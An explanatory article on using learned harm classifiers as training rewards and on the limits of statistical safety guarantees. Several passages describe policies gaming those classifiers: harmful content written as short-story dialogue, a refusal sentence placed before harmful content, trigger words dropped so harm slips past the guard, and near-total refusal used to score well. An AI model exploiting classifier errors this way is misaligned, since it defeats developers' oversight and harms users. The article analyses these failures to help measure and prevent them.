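# How reliable are learned harm classifiers as training signals?

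## How harm classifiers are used to train language models

A harm classifier is a model that scores a language model's responses for harm. Chatbot operators use harm classifiers to block harmful responses before users see them. Developers also use them during training, where the scores help determine which responses the language model becomes likely to write.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a simple case. Alibaba's Qwen team used Qwen3Guard, a model that sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The team had Qwen3-4B write eight responses to each prompt in a set of blunt and disguised harmful requests, then discarded every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. It used the remaining prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind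 that scored well. In the simpler of two set-ups, a response scored 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Qwen3Guard passes three of the eight responses to a prompt and flags the other five. Training then makes the three more likely and the five less likely, and no person reads any of them. If one of the three is a working guide to tracking someone's phone, written in cautious language, training reinforces it as strongly as the two harmless ones.

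Having people grade every response during training is impractical. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a reinforcement learning run that generated over 100 million responses in four weeks.

### How developers build a classifier

A harm classifier is trained on labelled examples. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University had crowdworkers check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, and the answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The Qwen team used more than 1.19 million examples and relied heavily on automation. Well-behaved chat models rarely write anything unsafe, so the team got unsafe responses from base models, which have had no safety training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels. On a small hand-labelled set, the vote reached an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines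 the share of harm caught with the share of flags that are correct; 1 is perfect).

A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Lowering the threshold for flagging catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. The training data also affects what gets flagged. When the Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the classifier began to pass borderline cases that it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to train a strict and a lenient model on different mixes of examples, and labelled text "controversial" when the two disagreed. Users of Qwen3Guard can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The reward described above used strict mode.

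Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard are guard models, which are classifiers trained specifically for moderation. An LLM judge is a general language model given a grading prompt. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) prints one such prompt in full. Under this prompt, the judge rates harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) based on what the response itself provides, regardless of the user's intent, so a refusal always gets 1. A developer can change a judge's definition of harm by editing the prompt, without collecting new labels. *REFLECTOR* (2026) trained a model using safety labels from an LLM judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

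A cost model learns mostly from comparisons. Crowdworkers see two responses to one prompt and pick the more harmful. The model then learns a score C that makes those choices probable:

P(response 1 is the more harmful) = σ(C₁ − C₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Comparisons alone rank responses but don't set a zero point that separates harmful from harmless. Ranking one bomb recipe as less harmful than another doesn't mean that either is acceptable. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safe and unsafe labels to the training objective, which pushes the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. On test data from the first round, their cost model ordered 74% of pairs as the crowdworkers had and put 96% of responses on the correct side of zero. In the two later rounds, it put about 85% on the correct side.

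### From a score to a training update

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. This distribution is called the policy, written π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters, θ.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out one round of training in four steps. The policy writes a group of G responses to a prompt. A checker scores each one. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. Then it adjusts the parameters. The comparison gives the group-relative advantage:

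Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

For the prompt above, with three rewards of 1 and five of 0, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passed response, including the disguised phone-tracking guide, gets an advantage of +1.29, and each flagged response gets −0.77. If all eight responses had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt, which is why the Qwen team removed such prompts.

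The adjustment itself is a policy gradient step:

change in θ = η × average over the group of [ Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) ]

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) makes response yᵢ more likely, and η sets the step size. A positive advantage Aᵢ moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The classifier affects the step only through the advantages, which are the step's only source of information about harm.

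This comparison within a group is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The Qwen team used GSPO, a closely related method.

Most recipes also charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason directly: a policy that maximises a learned reward and nothing else may exploit the reward model's errors. With the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the goal becomes

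maximise: average reward − κ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, usually the starting model, and KL is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. (Most papers write the weight κ as β, a letter that the miss rate needs below.) A response that the policy now writes ten times as often as the reference would contributes log 10, or about 2.3, to that average each time it appears. GRPO puts the charge straight into the training loss and leaves the rewards alone, so that it does not complicate the comparison within the group.

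The penalty can be quite weak in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a first stage of reinforcement learning that set the penalty's weight at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty no longer measured distance from the original model.

### Reward, mixed reward, or limit

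The most direct way to use a classifier is to make its score the whole reward, as in the Qwen case. *DeepSeek-R1* did this for its safety data, using a reward model trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used rewards from learned preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage, because it found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the policy scores well without doing what the designers wanted.

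A model rewarded only for safety can score well by refusing everything, and Qwen's guard-only run came close to doing so. Developers therefore usually reward helpfulness as well. The simplest method is to subtract a fixed multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score. Dai and colleagues tried seven multiples between 0.01 and 100 and found that the high and low ones improved one goal at the expense of the other. The Qwen team's second set-up instead takes the reward from a helpfulness model but caps it at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals.

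OpenAI multiplies. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that the company used for GPT-5:

reward = h × s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of a written policy to 1 for full compliance, and the helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A dangerous answer with s = 0 receives no reward, however helpful it is. In the same work, a judge filters unsafe answers out of the examples that the model learns to imitate before reinforcement learning begins.

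Combining a safety reward with a helpfulness score changes the effect of a classifier error. When the reward measures only safety, a harmful answer that the classifier misses earns 1, the same as a refusal. When helpfulness also counts, the harmful answer will often earn more, because it gives the user what they asked for. For example, if the safety reward is multiplied by a helpfulness score h, a missed harmful answer with h = 0.9 earns 0.9 and a polite refusal with h = 0.5 earns 0.5, so training favours the harmful answer. Yuan and colleagues narrow this gap by rewarding refusals that include an explanation and alternatives, but they do not remove it.

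The third use treats harm as a budget. Dai and colleagues maximise helpfulness on condition that the cost model's average score stays under a limit (an average, which is weaker than a limit on every response). With the limit written as d, the problem is

maximise: average r, subject to: average C ≤ d

Training algorithms handle such a condition by turning it into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

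maximise: average r − λ × (average C − d)

λ ← λ + step size × (average C − d), never below 0

λ rises while measured harm is above the limit, which increases the penalty on harm, and falls once harm drops below it, which gives helpfulness more weight. The second line follows because, as *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) derives, the slope of the problem with respect to λ is the gap between the limit and the expected cost. In practice nobody knows the expected cost, so *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, uses a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs instead.

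Liu and colleagues also give the best policy for any fixed λ, once the KL penalty is included:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp( (r − λC) / κ )

In the formula, one unit of harm score cancels λ units of helpfulness. The classifier's output, C, sets the penalty on each response, and its average sets λ for all of them.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two directions. A missed harm is a harmful response that it passes. A false alarm is a harmless response that it flags. Take 1,000 responses, with invented numbers:

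| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in fact | 240 | 60 (missed harms) | 300 |
| Harmless in fact | 70 (false alarms) | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, β, is the share of harmful responses that the classifier passes, here 60 / 300 = 0.20. The false-alarm rate, α, is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 70 / 700 = 0.10. Of the 690 responses that training would reward, 60 (8.7%) are harmful.

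A single number summarises both rates:

J = 1 − α − β

The classifier in the table has a J (Youden's index) of 0.70, which is its detection rate (0.80) minus its false-alarm rate (0.10). A perfect classifier has J = 1. At J = 0, a classifier flags harmful and harmless responses at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. Below zero, it flags harmless responses at a higher rate than harmful ones. J is more useful than accuracy when harm is rare. If 5% of responses are harmful, a classifier that passes everything is 95% accurate but has J = 0. However, J does not distinguish false alarms from missed harm. A classifier with α = 0.3 and β = 0 has the same J as one with α = 0 and β = 0.3, but only the second rewards harmful responses.

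"False positive" can mean opposite things in research on wrong rewards and research on moderation. Much of the best work on wrong rewards concerns answer checkers, which are programs or models that decide whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. There, a "positive" is a response that earns the reward, so a false positive is a bad answer that the checker accepts. The equivalent in harm classification is a missed harm. In papers on moderation, "positive" often means flagged, so a false positive is a false alarm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that certain false positives can make training collapse. A reader with a moderation background could take that as a warning about excessive caution, but the finding is about accepting bad answers. J is the same under either convention.

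### Why training asks more of a classifier than testing does

Someone who uses a classifier once, say to estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, can tolerate a known error rate because the classifier's verdicts do not change the responses. In training, each update makes the responses that the classifier passed more common, including harmful ones it passed by mistake. The next batch contains more of them, and the classifier scores that batch too. Rad and colleagues show that the equations for this process match those that biologists use for natural selection, with reward in place of fitness.

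Training against a classifier can raise its miss rate even if the classifier itself doesn't change. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses to risky prompts, and 500 are harmful. The classifier catches 495 of these and misses 5, all written as dialogue in a short story. Its miss rate is 1%, which would look excellent in an audit. Training then discourages responses like the 495 and reinforces the stories. If the policy later writes 50 harmful responses per thousand and all of them are stories that the classifier misses, the miss rate is 100%.

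The Qwen team did not evaluate its trained model with Qwen3Guard, because the model might have learned to satisfy that particular classifier. It used a separate LLM judge and a separate guard model instead. Published error rates seldom come with such a check. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty answer checkers and note that almost every error rate they collected comes from a fixed set of outputs. They suspect that such audits understate how often a policy in training finds errors it can exploit, but add that nobody has measured this directly.

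### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The misses in the story example do damage because they have something in common. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad, and systematic if its probability depends on some feature of the prompt or the response.

If every harmful response has the same 10% chance of passing an LLM judge, the judge's errors are random and the policy can't learn to exploit them. Rewording a scam email, for example, doesn't make it more likely to pass, so the miss rate stays at 10% however long training runs.

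A guard model makes a systematic error if it flags every answer that contains the word "bomb", including recipes for bath bombs, or every mention of a drug dose. A policy can learn to avoid these false alarms, for example by leaving the dose out of a proper medical answer. The Qwen team tried to prevent this kind of error by pairing examples, such as a request to make a bomb and a request to make a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat "make" as a sign of danger.

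Harm classifiers can also miss harmful content systematically. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence of refusal, such as an apology for being unable to help, into harmful responses that guard models had correctly flagged. Many of the verdicts changed to harmless, although the harmful content was still there. The likely cause is that harmless training examples tend to come from well-behaved models, which refuse, while harmful ones tend to come from models without safety training, which comply. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". A classifier can do well on such data by detecting apologies. The effect was much weaker in two guard models whose training data contained a wider variety of safe answers.

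A systematic missed harm becomes exploitable, in Gupta and Joshi's sense, when the policy produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. This depends on the policy as much as on the classifier. Suppose a guard model misses harmful text in Welsh. A policy that answers English prompts in English will almost never write in Welsh, so training has nothing to reward and the gap does no harm until someone adds Welsh prompts. The refusal sentence is more worrying because safety-trained models often write such sentences, and a policy only has to write one and then continue with the answer. Feng and colleagues inserted the sentences by hand and did not train a policy against the guards, so their experiment shows that the error is systematic but not how readily a policy would learn to exploit it.

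## What a safety constraint guarantees when a classifier measures the harm

Dai and colleagues began designing Safe RLHF (2023) with the condition that every response to every prompt must have a cost score of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce this, because a language model can write far more responses than anyone can check. They therefore limited the average cost instead, and trained the policy to be as helpful as possible within that limit.

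The trained models became much safer. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% after three rounds of training. But the constraint doesn't guarantee that improvement. It only requires a learned harm model's average score to stay below a threshold, and a policy can satisfy it while still producing a lot of harmful text.

### What an average can hide

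Suppose 90% of a policy's responses have a cost of −2 and the other 10% have a cost of +10. The average is

0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

This policy meets a limit of zero, although the cost model itself rates one response in ten as clearly harmful. If the harmless responses became more cautious and their scores dropped from −2 to −3, the average would improve to −1.7 without any change to the harmful tenth.

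Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They tested it by starting from a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer. Their method replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe response counts as zero and cannot offset a harmful one. In the example above, the average of max(C, 0) is 1, which is over the limit. When they trained the model with their method, the number of unsafe responses fell.

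*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole range of costs. Its method, RAD, ranks the costs of the trained model's responses and of a reference model's responses, then compares the two sets rank by rank. A developer can give extra weight to the worst responses, and one version compares only the highest costs. The cost model rated 97% of that version's responses safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF.

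That comparison uses the same cost model that supplied the training signal. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, to compare responses to a separate set of harmful prompts. It rated the tail-only version better than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and worse in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Both figures varied by about seven points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The best-performing version had a clearer lead, at 30.4% to 20.7%.

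Compensation disappears if the cost is 1 for a flagged response and 0 for a passed one. The average cost is then the flag rate, so a limit of 0.05 means the classifier may flag at most 5% of responses. This makes the effect of classifier errors on the guarantee easier to see.

### From the flag rate to the harm rate

Let h be the share of the policy's responses that are truly harmful. The classifier flags a share 1 − β of those, and it also flags a share α of the harmless ones. The total flag rate is

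m = (1 − β)h + α(1 − h) = α + J·h

and solving for h gives

h = (m − α) / J

The classifier flagged 31% of the 1,000 responses in the previous section's table, with α = 0.10 and J = 0.70. The formula gives (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.30, which is the table's true harm rate.

The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges. The formula works only if J is above zero.

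A limit of d on the flag rate therefore limits true harm to (d − α) / J, as long as α and β stay fixed. They stay fixed if the classifier's errors are random, but if the errors are systematic, α and β depend on what the policy writes, which training changes.

Take a flag limit of 5% and a classifier that starts with α = 4% and β = 20%. Suppose that training moves the policy towards responses on which the same classifier has α = 1% and β = 60%:

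| | α | β | J | True harm when 5% of responses are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy's responses | 4% | 20% | 0.76 | 1.3% |
| Trained policy's responses | 1% | 60% | 0.39 | 10.3% |

The flag rate is 5% in both rows, so a developer who watches only that rate would miss an almost eightfold rise in true harm.

The drop in false alarms contributes more to this than the change in the miss rate. True harm would be 2.8% if only the miss rate β changed, and 5.1% if only the false-alarm rate α changed. At α = 4%, harmless responses use up nearly four of the five percentage points that the limit allows. When the policy learns to avoid false alarms, for example by leaving out words that trigger the classifier, it frees most of that allowance for harmful responses. A fixed limit can therefore become looser while the classifier seems to be getting more accurate on harmless text.

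The formula also shows when a limit is impossible to meet. With α fixed at 4%, even a harmless policy would break a limit of 3%, so the training algorithm would keep raising λ, the weight on the harm penalty. If the classifier flags 2% of responses and the developer still assumes that α is 4%, the estimated harm rate is −2.6%. An estimate too far below zero to be sampling noise means that the assumed error rates are wrong for this policy.

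A very low flag rate is weak evidence that harm is rare if the classifier misses most harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines LLM judges that check automated agents handling customer transactions. The judges caught roughly a fifth of the known types of defect. In one part of the data the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover a defect rate from zero flags. Where it flagged one case in ten, correcting for the detection rate implied that 29% to 56% of cases were defective. The paper presents this range as an order-of-magnitude illustration because it measured the detection rate by defect type, not by individual case.

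When harm is rare, false alarms inflate the measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through a case in which 0.1% of content breaks the rules, and the classifier flags 90% of that content and 0.1% of harmless content. The measured rate is then 90% higher than the true rate, and about half of the flagged items are harmless.

### HC-RLHF: adding statistical confidence

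Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from samples, so a model trained with it can meet the limit on the training data and exceed it on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, in which the developer chooses a cost limit τ and an acceptable chance of failure δ, such as 10%.

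1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains a candidate model on the training set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint: average cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ. The margin K is larger when δ is smaller or there is less data. The margin is there because training consults the same prompts again and again, which can make a candidate look safer than it is.
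3. It runs the candidate on the test prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost: sample average + t × (sample standard deviation) / √n. Here n is the number of test responses, and t comes from Student's t-distribution (about 1.28 for large n and δ = 10%).
4. If the bound is at or below τ, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer can fall back on an earlier model.

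Suppose, for illustration, that the test responses have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 5, and that τ = 0. With 4,000 responses, the upper bound is about −0.2, so the candidate passes. With 100 responses and the same average, the bound is about +0.35, so the method returns nothing.

Under the main theorem, the probability that the algorithm returns a model whose average cost is above τ is at most δ. The researchers tested this in 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, using 1,000 prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. No trial failed, but with only 30 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 9.5%, so the result only narrowly supports the 10% guarantee. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the trials did not test the "no solution found" outcome.

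A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits. It used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 for the safety test, and checked the results on a large held-out set:

| Limit τ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF within the limit? | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF within the limit? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

This was a single trial, as the researchers acknowledge, so it provides little evidence about how often either method would fail, but the result fits what one would expect from the pessimistic margin.

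The bigger problem is that the theorem and both experiments define a model as "unsafe" if its average *learned* cost exceeds τ. If a cost model gave every short story a score of −20, including stories that contain working instructions for a bomb, a policy that wrote such stories could pass the safety test without contradicting the theorem.

The limit τ is also hard to interpret in HC-RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. A limit of 0 or −12 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm, although the paper's plots mark zero as the boundary of harmful text.

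Some outside evidence suggests that the method helps. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF response less harmful in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF response less harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This comparison doesn't measure how often either model's responses are harmful.

More test data would not close the gap between learned cost and harm. If both are on a scale from 0 to 1, then

average true harm = average learned cost + average classifier error

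where the error is the true value minus the classifier's score. HC-RLHF puts a confidence bound on the first term. For a flag rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points with 400 responses and 0.11 points with 40,000. The hundredfold increase in data makes the flag rate much more precise, but true harm could still be 1.3% or 10.3%, depending on the classifier's error rates.

The theorem also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set contains. The researchers note that this assumption may fail if people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, or if kinds of harmful prompt that were rare in training become common.

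### Reusing an error estimate after training

One way to correct the flag rate after training is to have people label some of the starting model's responses, measure α and β on those, and apply the formula. This works only if the classifier has the same error rates on the trained model's responses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly that can fail when judges mark exam answers as right or wrong. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.382 on Qwen 2.5 7B's biology answers but only 0.094 on Gemma 3 12B's answers to the same exam. In one comparison, the correction with shared error rates ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

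The correction divides by J, so it magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. If harm is rare and the assumed α is off by one percentage point, the estimated harm rate is off by about 1/J points, which is 1.3 points at J = 0.76 and more than 10 at J = 0.094. In Fiedler's simulations, where J was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, reusing the first model's error rates for the second gave a worse comparison than using the judge's raw verdicts.

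A trained policy is presumably more like its own starting model than Gemma is like Qwen. But training changes a policy in whatever direction the classifier rewards, whereas two unrelated models differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the judge. Labelling more of the starting model's responses doesn't help with this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes the same point about an audit of 288 labelled items that it used to correct scores on a separate set of 300. A larger audit would have narrowed the confidence interval, but the correction would still have depended on error rates being the same in both sets.

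It's possible to bound how much the error can grow if one knows how far the policy has moved. Let ε be the share of the starting policy's responses that are missed harms. (This is a share of all responses, equal to β × h.) The share of missed harms can't grow by more than the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the trained policy from the starting one. So, for the trained policy,

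share of missed harms ≤ ε + √(KL/2)

The same bound holds for any measure of error that runs from 0 to 1. Every harmful response is either flagged or missed, so the true harm rate is at most the flag rate plus the share of missed harms. With a flag limit of d, this gives

true harm rate ≤ d + ε + √(KL/2)

Unlike the formula with J, this guarantee doesn't require errors to be random, but it is very weak. With d = 5%, ε = 1% and a KL of only 0.02, the bound on true harm is 16%. Once KL reaches 2, the square root is 1, so the bound no longer limits true harm.

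KL divergence adds up over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response, so 2 is not a large value. A 400-token response reaches it with an average of 0.005 per token. The divergence also has to be measured from the model whose responses people used to measure the classifier's error. If a training run periodically replaces its reference model, as DeepSeek's did, its KL is measured from a different model and is usually smaller.

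Pinsker's inequality is not the tightest option. One can reduce each response to a single yes-or-no fact, whether it is a missed harm, and use the rule that the KL between these simplified distributions can't exceed the KL between the full ones. For ε = 1%, this gives:

| KL from the starting policy | Missed harms, by ε + √(KL/2) | Missed harms, by the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | at most 11% | at most 3.6% |
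| 0.5 | at most 51% | at most 22% |
| 2 | no limit | at most 58% |
| 4.6 | no limit | no limit |

The last row holds because a policy that writes only missed harms has a KL of log 100, or about 4.6, if those harms make up 1% of the starting policy's responses to each prompt. The table's rows are worst cases, and a real training run may move just as far from the starting policy without producing more missed harms. But the KL penalty would be the same in both cases.

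Missed harms are easier to limit if a developer leaves the model's weights alone and uses the classifier to choose among several responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this with the Safe RLHF constraint in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They find a suitable λ on a small set of prompts, have the frozen model write N responses to each new prompt, and pick the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times cost. If 1% of the model's responses are missed harms, the chance that a set of ten contains one is at most 10%, so the chosen response is a missed harm at most 10% of the time. Retraining has no such limit. The average-cost guarantee still covers only cost as a learned model measures it, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that λ may be wrong if real prompts differ from those used to set it.

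### Costs that err towards caution

If a classifier never missed harm (β = 0), most of these difficulties would disappear. It would flag every harmful response, so the true harm rate couldn't exceed the flag rate, and a developer could rely on that bound without knowing α.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, prove a result of this kind for agents that act in a series of steps, such as simulated cars. An evaluator watches a segment of the agent's behaviour and marks the whole segment unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. The method gives every moment the segment's label, then treats a type of moment as unsafe if it has appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

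An unsafe moment always makes its segment unsafe, so it always receives an unsafe label and the method never misses it. A safe moment, such as gentle braking just before a crash, can receive the wrong label if it often occurs close to unsafe ones. All the errors are therefore false alarms, and the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so any policy within the limit on learned cost is also within the limit on true cost.

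The proof relies on the feedback being "sufficient", meaning that every possible situation appears in the labelled data at least once. It also assumes that the evaluator never overlooks an unsafe moment, and it applies to the ideal solution to the learning problem, which a neural network only approximates in practice. These assumptions may be close to true in a simple control task, but they are unrealistic for language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, so a classifier has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them and can mistake safe responses for harmful ones or harmful responses for safe ones.

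One part of the method could transfer more easily to language models. Chirra and colleagues ask for new feedback when the agent enters situations missing from the labelled data, because the learned cost is most likely to be wrong there. The equivalent would be to ask people to judge the responses least like those in the classifier's training set. The researchers did not test this on language models.

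Developers can also make an ordinary classifier more cautious by lowering its threshold for flagging, but they then have to raise the flag limit to allow for the extra false alarms. If α is 15%, a policy can't meet a limit below 15% without learning to avoid the false alarms, perhaps by refusing harmless requests. A 15% bound on true harm is also too loose to be very useful. Lowering the threshold may not help with systematic errors either, since a classifier can give a very low harm score to a harmful response that opens with an apology.

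### What "certifiable" covers in Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, change both the cost model and the training objective. They train the cost model on safe and unsafe labels alone, without comparisons, partly because they found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to alarming keywords. In the objective, they replace the adjustable λ with a fixed one:

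maximise: average r − λ × max(average C − d, 0)

The penalty is zero while the average cost is within the limit d, and beyond that it grows in proportion to the excess. Keeping λ fixed avoids the instability that adjusting it during training can cause.

Their theorem specifies how large λ has to be for a permitted overshoot of ε. If no reward exceeds R_max in size and λ is at least R_max / ε, the policy that maximises this objective has an average cost of at most d + ε. It is also at least as helpful as the best policy that obeys the original limit.

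The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty. A policy that breaks the limit can beat it only if the extra reward is larger than the penalty, so the overshoot is at most the extra reward divided by λ. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, the extra reward is at most R_max and the overshoot is at most ε. The theorem as stated also allows negative rewards, down to −R_max, so the extra reward can be as large as 2R_max and the overshoot can reach 2ε.

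With rewards between 0 and 10, costs between 0 and 1, and a permitted overshoot of one percentage point, this requires a λ of at least 1,000. Pandit and colleagues say that they used a fixed, moderate value in practice and did not use R_max to choose it. The theorem also describes the best possible policy under the objective, which training may not reach. The certificate therefore doesn't automatically apply to the models in their experiments.

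Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only the average learned cost. The researchers say their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)", because a limit on every response would make training brittle. Since max(average C − d, 0) takes the average before it removes negative values, harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. Peng and colleagues prevent this by applying the same operation to each response separately.

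In the same work, the new learned cost model passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the new policy, but human experts judged 56 of those 898 (6.2%) unsafe. A certificate based on this cost model would count all 56 as safe.

It also shows that the guarantee depends heavily on the choice of prompts. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent, the new cost model rated 14 of the new policy's responses unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. A limit on average harm across mostly ordinary prompts gives little protection against harmful responses to unusual ones.

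### Human labels on the finished model

The most direct way to find out how harmful a trained model is would be to have people label a random sample of its responses. It would then not matter whether the classifier's error rates carry over, because the labeled responses come from the model that the developer intends to release.

Suppose people read 300 responses and find none harmful. If the true harm rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n clean labels is 3/n. If people find three harmful responses among the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%.

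This guarantee is far stronger than any of those above, and it takes a few days of labelling. It holds only if the prompts are a random sample of what users will send, the model does not change afterwards, and the labels are correct. The labels may not be correct, since crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF project agreed with each other on safety only 66.53% of the time. If labellers overlook a fifth of harmful responses, finding no harm in 300 responses gives an upper limit of 1.25% on the rate of harmful responses.

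Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a harmful model will pass by chance. A developer who tests 20 models, each with a harm rate of 1%, should expect one to pass with no harm found. Each new candidate therefore needs a stricter test or some other correction for the number of attempts. A developer who has used a set of prompts to improve the model also needs new prompts to test it.

For rare harms the method becomes expensive. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean labels, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A classifier can reduce the work, because it can score a very large sample while people label a small part of it:

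estimated harm = harm rate in the human-labelled sample + w × (flag rate in the large sample − flag rate in the human-labelled sample)

This is a form of prediction-powered inference. The term in brackets corrects for a labelled sample that happened to contain more or fewer flagged responses than usual, and the weight w depends on how well the classifier predicts the human labels.

Suppose the classifier flags 5% of 20,000 responses from the finished model. People label a random 500 of the 20,000 and find 30 harmful (6%). The classifier flagged 19 of those 30, plus 5 harmless responses, for a total of 4.8% of the sample. With w = 1, the estimate is 6% + (5% − 4.8%) = 6.2%. Its standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the 500 human labels alone. The classifier adds as much precision as another 350 human labels would, even though it missed 11 of the 30 harmful responses.

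A poor classifier makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the human labels correct for the classifier's errors. In Fiedler's simulations, 95% confidence intervals from this method contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every level of judge quality. Intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates contained it less often, even when the judge was moderately good. But this method needs new human labels for each new model, so a developer can't label the starting model's outputs once and reuse the results throughout training.

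A developer can also use labels to decide which responses to withhold. Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a threshold on a model's confidence score so that, with a stated probability, the error rate among outputs above the threshold is below a chosen target. A chatbot using this method would show users only the responses that the classifier scored as safe enough.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much any such method must withhold. If the model's error rate is μ and the target is a lower rate t, the share withheld must be at least

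(μ − t) / (1 − t)

A model that gives harmful responses 6% of the time would have to withhold at least 5.1% of its responses to reach a target of 1% among those it releases, even if the classifier's score ranked every harmful response below every harmless one. With a real classifier, it would have to withhold more. If the score carried no information, the only valid choice would be to withhold everything.

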